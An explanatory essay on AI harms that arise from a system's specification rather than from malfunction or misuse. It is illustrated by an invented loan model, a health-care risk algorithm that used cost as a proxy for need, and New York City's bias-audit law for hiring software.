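# AI harms that are not malfunctions: what transparency rules and robust engineering can and cannot fix

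## What it means for AI to do harm without malfunctioning

Harm from intended operation is harm that an artificial intelligence (AI) system causes while it meets its specification and nobody misuses it. The specification is what the system is supposed to do, whether written down or just understood. A system malfunctions when it departs from its specification, and a person misuses a working system by using it for purposes its provider never intended. A scheduling program or risk score causes harm from intended operation when it does its job for its intended users but still leaves people worse off because of something its makers took for granted.

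Governments and companies mostly respond to AI harms with two remedies. Transparency obligations are legal duties to disclose that a system is in use, how it works, how it performs, or what went wrong. Robust engineering is the design, testing, security and monitoring that make a system meet its specification reliably, including under stress and for all groups of people. Both remedies have had successes, but it is much less clear how far either can address a harm that follows from the specification itself.

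### A loan model that works

Suppose a bank uses a model to decide how much credit to offer each customer. The model is specified to forecast how much revenue each customer will bring in over five years, and the bank offers its largest credit lines to the customers with the highest forecasts.

Suppose a software update makes the model read monthly incomes as annual ones, and thousands of solvent customers lose their credit. This is a malfunction, which anyone can detect by comparing the output with the specification and a patch can fix. Now suppose the model works correctly, but an employee copies the names of the customers who pay the most in late fees and sells them to a fraudster. This is misuse, and the natural remedies are access controls, logs and prosecution.

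Suppose a bank's lending model makes forecasts that are accurate to within a few percent for men, women and every age group. Nobody has hacked it, and the bank has published forty pages on how it works. But a customer who repays on time brings the bank perhaps €50 a year, while one who is always slightly behind brings €600 in interest and penalties, so the model offers the biggest credit lines to people who will struggle to repay them. Some of them go bankrupt. Every component worked as it should, so the objection is to the goal the bank gave the model.

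Real cases are messier than the loan model. *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025) reviews more than 200 entries in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms, and derives six mechanisms from them. The one closest to the loan model is "integration harm", in which a working system does damage as a side effect of where someone has deployed it. Starbucks, for example, used an algorithm to assign shifts according to predicted store traffic. It saved the company money but gave workers constantly changing schedules, often at short notice, with weekly hours that varied dramatically. In Chicago, the police installed ShotSpotter, a network that listens for gunfire. It generated about 70 dispatches a day, twice the earlier number, and a 2024 evaluation found that officers then reached emergency callers later and were less likely to make an arrest.

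Most schemes for sorting AI harms have no separate category for this kind. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which covers general-purpose systems such as chatbots, divides risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, which result from widespread deployment across society. One bank's model would fit none of the three. In *The AI Risk Repository*, Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2026) gathered 1,725 risks from 74 earlier frameworks and sorted them partly by intent, classing 35% as intentional and 35% as unintentional. "Intentional" there means that the outcome was an expected result of pursuing a goal, so the bankruptcies would count as intentional if anyone at the bank had foreseen them and unintentional if not. The coding scheme in *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), written for 1,901 incidents, does separate intended purpose from misuse. But coders using it must ignore whether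 the system worked, so the misread incomes and the accurate forecasts fall into the same category.

Counts of AI incidents are a poor guide to how often AI causes harm while working as intended, partly because of vocabulary inherited from safety engineering. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) follows that tradition in defining a "failure mode" as the specific way a system departs from its intended function. On that definition, a system that always works as intended has no failure mode to record, even if it causes harm. Hoffmann also notes that the AI Incident Database relies on journalists, who are more likely to report a spectacular misuse than an unpredictable shift rota.

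### Harm and wrong

Some people whom the loan model leaves worse off have no grievance. *Algorithmic Harms and Algorithmic Wrongs* (Diberardino, Baleshta and Stark, 2024) borrows a distinction between harms and wrongs from the legal philosopher Joel Feinberg. A harm is a setback to an interest, which leaves a person worse off than they would otherwise have been. People have an interest in anything whose condition makes them better or worse off. A wrong is unjust treatment, meaning a morally indefensible act or omission.

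Harming someone and wronging them usually go together, but either can occur alone. If an automated system justifiably selects an employee for a layoff, the layoff harms the employee without wronging them. If a hiring algorithm rejects an applicant for belonging to a protected class, the rejection wrongs the applicant, even if they lost nothing because they already preferred another employer's offer.

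This matters for the remedies because engineers can count setbacks far more easily than injustices. Suppose the bank's auditors find that the model pushes more women than men into costly debt, and the engineers even out the numbers. That corrects one wrong, the disparity. But if it was also wrong to seek out customers for their late fees, the bank is still wronging both women and men.

Diberardino and colleagues acknowledge known weaknesses in Feinberg's account. It does not count a harm that prevents a worse one as a harm, and people who have learned to expect little may not notice that they have suffered a setback. It also lets people choose a convenient baseline for comparison. A customer with an oversized credit line may be worse off than a cautious loan officer would have left them, but better off than with a payday lender, and the bank would probably prefer the second comparison. Diberardino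 and colleagues nevertheless draw a firm rule from the distinction. If developers can reasonably anticipate that a system will wrong people, they should not build it, whereas if it causes harms that are not wrongs, they should redesign it to reduce them. This rule requires a moral judgment before any engineering, and people disagree about that judgment in the most troublesome cases.

### Transparency as a chain

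A disclosure duty changes someone's credit line only if the bank discloses something, someone able to judge it reads it, that person can act, and the bank then changes the system. *Five policy uses of algorithmic transparency and explainability* (2023) gives a similar account of accountability, taken from Metcalf and colleagues, in which some actors provide information, others evaluate it, and consequences follow.

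Disclosure sometimes does lead to a remedy. Arkansas used an algorithm to set hours of home care for people with disabilities, and many had their hours cut drastically although their health had not changed. According to Hoffmann, neither the state agency nor the vendor found anything wrong until a lawsuit forced them to inspect the software. It mishandled conditions such as diabetes and cerebral palsy, and the calculations were incorrect for more than 19% of beneficiaries. Unlike ordinary disclosure, the lawsuit provided readers with a strong motive and a judge with power over the agency. It also helped that they found a mistake, since few people defend a mistake once it is visible. The fortieth page of the bank's document would instead reveal a business decision, which the bank can defend.

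People have occasionally found ways to expose bad treatment and act on it without the help of a court. *Towards Meaningful Transparency in Civic AI Systems* (Murray-Rust, Alfrink and Zaga, 2025) describes Turkopticon, a tool for workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. Amazon had designed the marketplace so that workers could not share information about jobs. Turkopticon let them see which clients behaved badly, and because they could also talk to one another, they could push together for better work.

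The best-known account of the limits of transparency is Ananny and Crawford's 2018 article *Seeing without knowing*, which lists ten. Murray-Rust and colleagues summarize its main criticisms of transparency as an ideal: it equates seeing a system with understanding it, assumes the system will not change while people examine it, and treats those people as if they held power when they are often subject to it.

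Each criticism applies to a different link. If the bank retrains its model every month, a document written in January describes a model that is no longer in use by spring. Disclosing a large volume of information can also hide things. *AI Transparency in the Age of LLMs* (2023), which draws on Ananny and Crawford among others, warns that organisations can use transparency to deliberately obscure information and to shift responsibility onto users who lack the training to understand what they receive.

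For disclosure to work, someone has to read the document. The public-administration scholar David Heald calls transparency nominal when information is available but its audience cannot use it, and effective when the audience can. *Designing Accountable Systems* (2021) makes the same point, citing Ananny and Crawford, and *Transparent to whom* argues that nobody can hold an algorithm to account without a critical audience. Meehan (2023), in *Transparency Won't Be Enough for AI Accountability*, adds that people often do not know what information they want, and that companies spend large sums on disclosures that go unread.

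A customer who understands a lender's disclosure but has no other lender to go to cannot act on what they have learned. *AI Transparency in the Age of LLMs* suggests that such disclosure can even give people a false sense of control. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023) cites Ananny and Crawford's observation that organisations often keep their bad practices unless the public or the government puts pressure on them.

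Most of this argument rests on concepts and cases, with few measurements. Murray-Rust and colleagues do cite some experimental support from Poursabzi-Sangdeh and others, who found that models that looked easy to interpret did not improve their users' decisions. Smith (2025) makes a more basic criticism in *If transparency is the solution, are we really addressing the problems*, arguing that the whole approach misdescribes the problem as a shortage of information. Explaining why an algorithm denied someone benefits does not change the data sources, the vendor's commercial interests or any systemic bias. This criticism seems right about the loan model's design, but it somewhat underestimates how explanations could change the model's effects. Some customers who learned why they had received such a generous offer would turn it down and benefit, though the bank would keep making the same offer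 to everyone else.

### What a test can find

Robust engineering means comparing what a system does with its specification and removing the differences. *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (Raji, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a Nest Labs smoke and carbon monoxide detector that owners could silence with a wave of the hand. The company's own tests showed that the sensor could switch the alarm off when nobody meant to, and a recall followed in 2014. Everyone agreed on what a smoke alarm is for, so the test result was enough to decide what to do.

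Engineers distinguish verification, which checks whether a product meets its specification, from validation, which checks whether a product that meets the specification does what people need. For a smoke alarm, verification might check that it sounds within thirty seconds at a stated density of smoke. Validation would check whether thirty seconds at that density leaves a sleeping family time to get out. Bench tests cannot answer that second question, because it requires evidence from fires and from how people behave in them.

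Verification tests check whether a system behaves as its specification allows. They don't check whether that behaviour meets people's needs, so a system can pass every test and still fail to meet those needs. Harder tests, more frequent tests and separate tests for each sex or race all raise confidence that the system meets its specification, but they cannot show that the specification is wrong, because it defines what counts as a pass. An engineer who watches the tests may come to doubt the specification, and many good corrections begin that way, but that doubt comes from the engineer's own judgement, and the system would still have passed.

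Careful validation would prevent a good deal of harm from intended operation, but its result depends on whose needs go into N. If the need is the bank's, the loan model passes validation too, because the bank needs revenue and the model brings it in. Raji and colleagues meet the same difficulty when they try to say what it means for an AI product to function. The definition cannot be fitness for intended use, because some intended uses are impossible, or living up to the vendor's claims, because the vendor may have chosen a specification that does not solve the problem. "Meeting stakeholder expectations" is so broad that it includes most of AI ethics.

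### Kinds of assumption

Here, an assumption is something that a system depends on but its tests do not check. Two terms from the social sciences help describe the most common assumptions. A construct is what someone wants to know, such as whether a person can afford a loan, and a proxy is the recorded quantity used in its place. The table lists five kinds of assumption, with an invented example of each from the bank.

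| Kind of assumption | At the bank | What could expose it |
|---|---|---|
| A wrong proxy | The bank wants to know who can afford a loan and uses past borrowing as its measure, so people who have never borrowed look like bad risks | A better measure of the same thing, such as income left after rent |
| A doubtful construct | A vendor sells an "honesty" score that it computes from an applicant's typing rhythm | Research on whether honesty shows in typing at all |
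| A disputed purpose | The bank forecasts divorces accurately and refuses mortgages to couples it expects to part | Public argument, since no dataset can settle it |
| A badly chosen objective | The model maximises revenue and finds the people who pay late | A look at who ends up paying |
| An effect that appears only when many systems add up | Every lender buys the same model, so one refusal becomes a refusal everywhere | Records from all the lenders together |

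These assumptions differ in how much the usual remedies can help. A wrong proxy is the easiest to fix, since someone who finds a better measure can replace the old one and test the result. If the construct itself is doubtful, there is no better measure to switch to. Badly chosen objectives also worry researchers who study much more capable AI, which might pursue a flawed goal very competently. The combined effect of lenders' models is hard to address for a different reason, which is that each lender can truthfully report that its own model treats applicants well. A single system may rest on several of these assumptions.

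### The objection that the systems do not work

Raji and colleagues would be suspicious of the loan model because it works so well. They argue that scholars, journalists and regulators habitually discuss the ethics of AI products as though the products did what their sellers claim, when very often they do not. In Michigan, a system called MiDAS falsely flagged more than 20,000 people for unemployment fraud. A facial recognition pilot by New York's transit authority had a reported error rate of 100%. In Britain, the company that ran an English test for visa applicants used voice recognition to look for cheating and identified 97% of all tests as suspicious. It classed 58% of 58,459 tests as invalid, and the Home Office began cancelling visas based on the results.

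Weighing the benefits of such systems against their harms to privacy or fairness assumes that they have benefits. Raji and colleagues call this the functionality assumption, and they think it helps the sellers. They borrow Lee Vinsel's term "criti-hype" for criticism that relies on the marketing it attacks. They give the example of Cambridge Analytica, which had a fearsome reputation even though its personality scores turned out to be barely better than chance.

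Focusing on whether a product works also has a practical advantage, because courts and regulators have long experience with products that fail, while claims about discrimination or due process raise hard legal questions. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission can act against misleading claims, and buyers have warranties. This focus makes even discrimination cases easier, because an employer who wants to justify a tool with unequal effects must first show that it predicts something.

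Failure was the most common mechanism in the random sample of 200 incidents that Hoffmann used to check the six categories. It contributed to 89 of them. Anyone who suspects that a harm comes from a deep assumption should therefore first rule out bad software. But the evidence does not show that failure explains nearly all harms. Raji and colleagues built their taxonomy from 283 cases that they had selected because a failure of the technology caused the reported harm, so the cases illustrate how AI fails but cannot show what share of harm comes from failure. Hoffmann's failure category also includes biased output, some of which comes from systems that met their specifications.

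The taxonomy also includes harms that repair cannot fix. Its first category is "impossible tasks", such as inferring from a face whether someone is a criminal, where the data have no plausible connection to what is being predicted. Raji and colleagues count these as failures to function, which they are in the sense that matters to a buyer. But the software may pass all its makers' tests, and better engineering will not help. Raji and colleagues acknowledge that such criticism sometimes rests on philosophical or morally contested grounds, which makes it hard to use in practice. For doubtful constructs and many wrong proxies, then, the disagreement is largely about what to call the problem.

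It goes deeper for the other kinds of assumption. One way to tell is to imagine the system becoming more accurate and ask what happens to the harm. The harm from MiDAS would shrink towards nothing, but the loan model would get better at finding people who pay late, and more of them would go bankrupt. We can't expect this kind of harm to fade with time either. In 2022 Raji and colleagues called it extremely premature to worry about AI so capable that people lose control of it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, however, describes general-purpose systems that pass professional licensing exams in law and medicine, although they still sometimes fabricate information. As systems improve, "it does not work" will be the right objection less often, at least for products built on the newest models. The objection remains as strong as ever for the much simpler tools that many public agencies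 still use.

Once it is clear whether a system worked, four questions apply to any particular case: what assumption was the system built on, what did disclosure change, what did engineering change, and what harm remained? A published audit or a better accuracy score counts as a change only if it changed someone's medical care, job, benefits or liberty. Harm can remain after a remedy because the assumption produces it or because nobody enforced the remedy, and only the first case requires a different remedy.

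## A health-care algorithm that used cost to measure need

Many American hospitals and insurers run "high-risk care management" programs for patients with complicated illnesses. The programs provide extra primary care appointments and dedicated nurses to coordinate treatment. They are expensive, so health systems use software to help choose the patients. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, examined one of the most widely used products and found that it passed over many Black patients who were sicker than the white patients it picked. They did not name the product, but Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023), in *Against Predictive Optimization*, identify it as Optum's ImpactPro. By industry estimates, tools of this type score roughly 200 million Americans a year.

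The software reads a year of each patient's insurance claims, including age, sex, diagnoses, procedures, medications and costs. It does not use race. Its risk score is a forecast of the patient's total medical spending for the following year. The hospital in the study automatically put forward every patient above the 97th percentile and asked doctors to consider everyone above the 55th.

The construct was need for care, and the proxy was spending. Spending seemed a reasonable choice because sick people's care usually costs more, insurers record costs carefully, and the program was partly meant to save money.

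### Two patients with the same illnesses

Suppose Ann and Beth have the same four chronic conditions, equally severe. Ann sees specialists regularly, and her care costs $9,000 a year. Beth has the same insurance but can rarely leave work for an appointment, so her care costs $7,200. Suppose also that their costs stay the same from year to year and that the model has learned this, so its forecasts for both women are exactly right. If the program takes everyone with a forecast above $8,500, it takes Ann but not Beth.

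Beth's care costs $1,800 per condition, so she would need a fifth condition to reach $9,000 and get the same score as Ann. She would then have 25% more conditions than Ann. Checking the forecasts against the bills could never reveal the problem, because the bills contain the same gap. A model that counted conditions would have given both women a score of four.

### What the study measured

Obermeyer and colleagues studied all primary care patients in risk-based insurance contracts at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. Their main sample included 6,079 Black patients, observed over 11,929 patient-years, and 43,539 white patients, observed over 88,080 patient-years (one patient-year is one person's data for one calendar year). All of them had insurance, 71.2% through commercial plans and the rest through Medicare, the federal program mainly for older people.

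For each patient-year the researchers had the score, the data behind it, the costs that followed, and medical records with diagnoses, laboratory results and vital signs. They compared Black and white patients who had the same score. If R is the score and Y is some later outcome, an unbiased score satisfies

E[Y | R, Black] = E[Y | R, white]

which means that, at any given score, the average outcome is the same for both groups. Statisticians call this calibration, and a score can have it for one outcome and lack it for another.

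When Y is cost, the equation roughly holds, since Black and white patients with similar scores went on to have similar costs. At the median score, costs were $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for white patients. In the top 5% of scores, they were $35,541 and $34,059.

Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same risk score. At the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions, 26.3% more than the 3.8 among white patients. Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anemia at the same scores. Obermeyer and colleagues used earlier medical studies to calculate that the gap in blood sugar alone implied a 30% difference in death rates.

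Black patients' care cost $1,801 less per year than that of white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, and $1,144 less than that of white patients with the same specific illnesses. All the patients had insurance, so lack of coverage cannot explain the gap. Obermeyer and colleagues point to difficulties with transport, the demands of jobs and child care, and mistrust and bias between doctors and patients. They cite a trial in which Black patients randomly assigned to a Black doctor took up more of the recommended preventive care than those assigned to a white doctor.

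The doctors who reviewed the scores corrected very little of the bias. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Picking patients at random within each score level would have given 18.3%, and picking those with the worst predicted health at each level would have given 26.9%.

### Changing the target

The researchers ran a simulation to estimate how many patients the bias affected. They replaced white patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients from just below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the Black share of automatically selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%.

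That figure measures the size of the gap, but it is easy to mistake for the result of fixing the algorithm. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), for example, attributes the rise to 46.5% to switching the target from cost to illness. Obermeyer and colleagues tested that switch and found a smaller effect. They trained three models in the same way, changing only the target, and tested them on a held-out third of the data.

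| Target of the model | Share of all costs among the top 3% of patients | Share of all active chronic conditions among them | Black patients among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

The third model selected nearly twice the share of Black patients that the first did, and it predicted cost almost as accurately. A hospital comparing the three on accuracy alone might have seen little reason to prefer one.

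The researchers then contacted the manufacturer, which repeated the analysis on its national data for 3,695,943 commercially insured patients. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. As a first step, the two teams kept the existing model but replaced its cost target with an index that combined predicted health and predicted cost. The excess fell to 7,758, a reduction of 84%. The change required no new statistical technique, and the model still had no information about race.

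The 84% figure probably overstates somewhat how well the repair worked, because it counts only recorded illnesses. As *Designing Equitable Algorithms* (2023) points out, a diagnosis of diabetes often depends on how regularly the patient sees a doctor, and Black patients see primary care doctors less often than white patients with the same health-related attributes. If nobody has diagnosed one of Beth's four conditions, a target based on diagnoses will miss it, and so will any check that uses the same records.

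Some developers have only cost data to train on. Because cost is the wrong target, ordinary engineering improvements to their models can make the harm worse. *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (2023) compared simple and complex models that predicted cost, using the data that Obermeyer and colleagues released. The simple model found more high-need patients at every program size. For example, a model that uses only diagnoses would give Ann and Beth the same forecast, while one that also uses their past bills would predict cost better but leave Beth out.

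### Why this audit reached the assumption

The cost target was public. In 2016 the Society of Actuaries published an evaluation of ten widely used algorithms, including this one, which judged them by how well they predicted cost. Researchers had known for at least two decades that the health system spent less on Black patients than on white patients with the same needs. Singh and Ramamurthy (2019), in *Understanding racial bias in health using the Medical Expenditure Panel Survey data*, found the same bias in models trained on a public national survey. Someone could have connected these facts without private data, but only a comparison of patients' actual scores with their actual illnesses got the manufacturer to act.

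The researchers got the access they needed for this comparison mostly by luck. Companies usually keep such algorithms proprietary, so outsiders have to guess how they work. Here a hospital had both the scores and the medical records, and it worked with independent researchers. The researchers had no contact with the manufacturer until they had finished, and no confidentiality agreement limited what they could publish.

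Having a better proxy depended less on luck, because hospitals routinely record diagnoses and test results. Many other institutions have no second measure, including courts that want to forecast crime but have only arrest records.

It also helped, partly by luck, that the developer, the hospitals and the patients could all accept the goal of helping the sickest. Sick patients are usually expensive, so the developer could move towards predicting health while keeping cost, which its customers cared about, in the new index. However, according to *Ethical Machine Learning in Health Care* (2020), some developers predict high costs because they want to reduce total spending. For them, cost is what the algorithm is meant to predict, so leaving Beth out is the correct result. More data about her health would not settle this disagreement about the goal.

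The manufacturer's cooperation was also luck, and Obermeyer and colleagues warn that other developers may behave differently. The researchers offered to help remove bias from other health-care algorithms for free, according to *Research Insights*, a publication of NIHCM, the foundation that funded the study.

An audit without these advantages could easily have cleared the product, since its cost forecasts were about equally accurate for both races. In *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms*, Coston, Kawakami and colleagues (2022) argue that validity has to come before fairness, because a fairness test means little if the model predicts the wrong thing. They note that the British government's Data Ethics Framework, a self-assessment for people building such systems, does not address proxy outcomes. *A bias evaluation checklist for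 predictive models* does address them, by including the question of whether the target is an appropriate proxy for patients' outcomes or needs, but an auditor still needs an independent measure of need to answer it.

### American rules since 2024

In May 2024 the Office for Civil Rights at the US Department of Health and Human Services issued a rule under Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, which bans discrimination in health programs that receive federal money. The office cited the 2019 study when explaining the rule's section on algorithms, 45 C.F.R. § 92.210. That section forbids covered hospitals and insurers from discriminating through tools that support decisions about patient care. They must also make reasonable efforts to identify tools with inputs that measure race, color, national origin, sex, age or disability, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from using them.

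This duty to search starts from a tool's inputs, which may not reveal a bad target. The *Algorithmic Bias Playbook* by Obermeyer and co-authors, quoted in *Patient-Centered Appraisal of Race-Free Clinical Risk Assessment* (2021), reports that wrong targets are by far the more common of two kinds of algorithmic bias, and that a model aimed at a biased proxy stays biased whatever its inputs. The duty would have covered the cost algorithm, but only because it used age and sex. A tool that used only past bills would still leave Beth out, yet it might fall outside the duty to search, though not outside the general ban.

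The rule remains in force. A federal court struck down parts of it in October 2025, but only to the extent that they expanded sex discrimination to include gender identity. The Federal Register notice (2026) does not list the section on algorithms among those parts, and HHS said in June 2026 that it would keep enforcing the rule's protections against racial discrimination.

A related protection has weakened. Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bans racial discrimination in federally funded programs, and agencies' regulations had applied it to practices with unequal effects, even if nobody intended them (disparate impact). The Department of Justice (2025) removed disparate-impact liability from its Title VI regulations in December 2025, and HHS did the same in July 2026. HHS argued that the old provisions encouraged hospitals to balance their patients by race. It will still consider statistical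 disparities, but only as evidence of intentional discrimination.

The cost algorithm is an example of what this could miss, since its bias came from an ordinary technical choice and nothing suggests that anyone intended it. The researchers used race to find the fault, but the corrected model did not use it as an input, so the repair involved no racial balancing. When the Justice Department changed its rule, NHeLP, a health-law advocacy group, warned that discriminatory effects in health care would become harder to identify and remedy. LeadingAge's *HHS Eliminates Disparate Impact Provisions from Title VI Regulations* (2026) points out that the HHS change applies only to Title VI, so the Section 1557 rule remains in place. But that rule's section on algorithms does not specify whether an unintended racial disparity counts as discrimination, which matters much more now that the Title VI provisions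 are gone.

None of these rules forbids cost targets, and it is hard to tell how common they still are. Obermeyer and colleagues reported a plan to include better targets in a future version of the product, but a plan does not show that the version was released. In 2023, Wang and colleagues still listed health-care costs as ImpactPro's target, but they relied on the 2019 study, so their list does not show what Optum was selling by then.

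### The number of places

Even a perfect ranking would not create more places in the program. The study covered about 100,000 patient-years, so the top 3% is about 3,000 of them. Raising the Black share from 17.7% to 46.5% would transfer roughly 860 of these from white patients to sicker Black patients. That is fairer, but many of the people who lost places would also have several chronic conditions. Whether 3% is enough depends on how many nurses and appointments the hospital is willing to pay for.

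The new target also keeps what Obermeyer and colleagues describe as a key assumption of these programs, that the patients with the greatest needs will benefit most. Some patients may be too sick for a nurse's phone call to make much difference, while the same call might keep a moderately ill patient out of the hospital. To find out who benefits most, a hospital would have to measure the program's effect on different kinds of patients, for instance by offering scarce places at random among people with similar needs.

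A better score also does not remove the obstacles that made Beth's care cheaper. If she gets into the program, a nurse may help her find appointments that fit around her job, but patients just below the cut-off will have the same trouble getting care as before.

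## New York City's law on audits of hiring software

The researchers who exposed the health-care algorithm depended on a hospital's willingness to share its records. New York City tried to make audits less dependent on luck by requiring them. Since July 2023, employers there may use certain kinds of software to screen candidates only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year and the results are public. According to *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024), no other jurisdiction had required bias audits of commercial algorithms.

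### What employers must do

The New York City Council passed *Local Law 144 of 2021* in November 2021. The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), which enforces the law, issued the final rules in April 2023. The law covers software that uses machine learning, statistics or AI to produce a score, ranking or recommendation, and that "substantially" assists or replaces human judgment in screening people for a job or a promotion.

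Under the rules, a tool meets that test only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. For example, the law covers a shop that gives a video-interview tool's score 40% of the weight and the manager's opinion and the references 30% each, but not a shop that uses the same tool and weights all three equally. Employers set these weights themselves, and Wright and colleagues point out that the law has no formal procedure for challenging an employer who decides that its tool is not covered.

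An employer covered by the law must have the tool audited every year by someone who had no part in making, selling or using it and has no financial interest in the employer or the vendor. Before using the tool, the employer must post a summary of the audit on its website, including the number of applicants in each group and how they fared. At least ten business days before using the tool, it must also tell candidates who live in the city that it will do so and which qualifications and characteristics the tool will assess. The employer can give this notice on its website. The notice must explain how to request another selection process if one is available, but employers need not offer one.

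The penalty is up to $500 for a first violation and $500 to $1,500 for later ones, and each day of unlawful use is a separate violation. Wright and colleagues put the theoretical maximum at $547,500 a year. The law does not penalize a bad audit result. The law firm Ogletree notes that, according to the city's guidance, employers do not have to act on what the audit finds.

### The impact ratio

The main number in a bias audit is the impact ratio. For a tool that decides who advances, the auditor first calculates each group's selection rate, which is the number of people who advanced divided by the number who applied. Then:

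impact ratio = selection rate of the group ÷ selection rate of the most selected group

Here is an invented example from a shop that screens 700 applicants.

| Group | Applied | Advanced | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 400 | 200 | 50% | 1.00 |
| Black | 200 | 84 | 42% | 0.84 |
| Asian | 100 | 38 | 38% | 0.76 |

Under the four-fifths rule, US federal agencies generally regard a ratio below 0.8 as evidence that a selection method disadvantages a group. The shop's tool falls below 0.8 for Asian applicants. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal civil rights law in the workplace, calls the 0.8 threshold merely a rule of thumb. Local Law 144 requires auditors to calculate the ratios but sets no minimum. The auditor repeats the calculation for men and women and for each combination of sex and race, but need not look at age or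 disability.

When a tool only gives scores and leaves the cut-off to the employer, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median of all applicants. That can be misleading, because few employers with hundreds of applicants interview half of them. An employer that interviews only the top tenth could publish a ratio of 1.00 and still interview almost nobody from one group, as long as enough of that group score slightly above the median.

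### What employers published

In autumn 2023, Wright and colleagues had 155 Cornell University students look for audits and notices as a job seeker would, spending up to half an hour on each employer. They checked 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Only 11 employers had posted both.

The study cannot show that about 95% of these employers were breaking the law, because a missing report or notice has several possible explanations. An employer with no report on its website may be in breach, but it may also not use such software, give the software's score too little weight for the law to apply, or still be waiting for an auditor. An employer may also have emailed its notice to applicants, and the students would not have seen it because they did not apply. Outsiders cannot tell these cases apart. Wright and colleagues call the result "null compliance" because nobody can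 calculate a rate of non-compliance without knowing which employers the law covers. Of the 26 employers that answered a follow-up email, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One said it had stopped using such tools for New York jobs but used them elsewhere, a rare visible example of the law changing how an employer treats applicants.

Nearly all of the 386 impact ratios in the published reports were above 0.8. These ratios probably make the tools look better than they are. In a companion study, people who conduct these audits told interviewers that many tools, if not most, break the four-fifths rule. They also said that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. A lawyer could reasonably advise a client not to publish, since a bad ratio on a company's own website is useful evidence for anyone suing it, and a lawsuit can cost far more than the city's fines.

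Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, collected every audit they could find up to November 2024, a total of 116 in 44 reports. In 53% of the audits, at least one ratio was below 0.8. An audit contains many ratios, and a single low one is enough to put it in the 53%.

Missing data were a bigger problem. In 83% of the audits, the auditor did not know the race or sex of some applicants, and in several the unknown applicants far outnumbered the known ones. Suppose that another 100 people applied to the shop without stating their race. If they were all Black and the tool rejected them all, the selection rate for Black applicants would be 84 out of 300, or 28%, and the impact ratio would be 0.56 instead of 0.84. If the tool advanced them all, the ratio would be 1.23. Gerchick and colleagues did this calculation for the audits that disclosed how many applicants had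 missing data, and found that 70% of the ratios could be below 0.8. They acknowledge that these applicants are unlikely to all belong to one group. When they assumed the same mix of groups as among the known applicants, 28% of the ratios could be below 0.8.

The rules also let auditors pool data from different jobs and employers, which can hide a disparity completely. Say a tool advances 60% of men and 30% of women for warehouse jobs, and the reverse for cashier jobs, with equal numbers applying for each. The impact ratio is 0.5 for women in warehouse jobs and 0.5 for men in cashier jobs, but the pooled ratio is 1.00. Pooling could be one reason for a Stanford study's finding, reported by Dunham (2026) in *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair*, that hiring tools can pass bias audits and still discriminate by race and role.

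### Enforcement

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of DCWP's enforcement over the law's first two years and judged it ineffective. The agency had checked 32 companies' published audits and found one problem. State auditors checked the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The potential violations concerned the quality of the bias audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and how companies had posted the results, according to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. (Their firm, DCI Consulting, sells these audits.) All 32 companies came from lists of employers that had published an audit, so the checks could not catch employers that had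 published nothing.

DCWP relied mainly on complaints to find those employers. But when the state auditors made test calls to the city's 311 hotline, 75% never reached the agency, and one caller was told to complain to the employer. In Mayuga (2025), *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*, the agency's then head told the City Council that it had not received many complaints, had no expertise in AI or discrimination, and had received no new resources to make up for this. The small number of complaints is weak evidence that employers were complying, since candidates are unlikely to complain about a tool they do not know about, and most of the test complaints did not get through.

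The agency fully accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations, including better handling of complaints and closer review of audits. It declined to research why complaints were so rare, to set up a process for finding violations nobody had complained about, or to investigate all the potential violations the state auditors had found. Wright and colleagues wrote that the law gives the agency no power to investigate proactively, but the Comptroller found that the law allows proactive enforcement and that the agency rarely used it.

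Enforcement may become much stricter. Sam Levine, who previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, took over DCWP in early 2026. According to WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), he has more money and staff, a new research division and an early focus on algorithmic decisions. The law firm advises companies to inventory their hiring tools. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* reports that Levine's AI strategy, announced in autumn 2026, emphasizes enforcing existing laws.

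The city has shown less interest in changing what the audits measure. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Regulatory Agenda for FY 2027* (2026) lists planned consumer protection rules on hidden fees, subscriptions and funeral prices. The audit rules are in the same chapter, but the agenda lists no new rules on hiring tools there. The City of New York's *Local Law 25 of 2026* requires a study of how such tools affect city employees but does not amend Local Law 144.

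### Could a better disclosure law work?

Better drafting could fix much of this. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that employers send every audit to the agency in a standard format, for a public archive of current and past audits. They also want audits to cover more groups. The city could go further by extending the law to any tool whose score counts at all in a decision, which would remove most of employers' freedom to exempt themselves.

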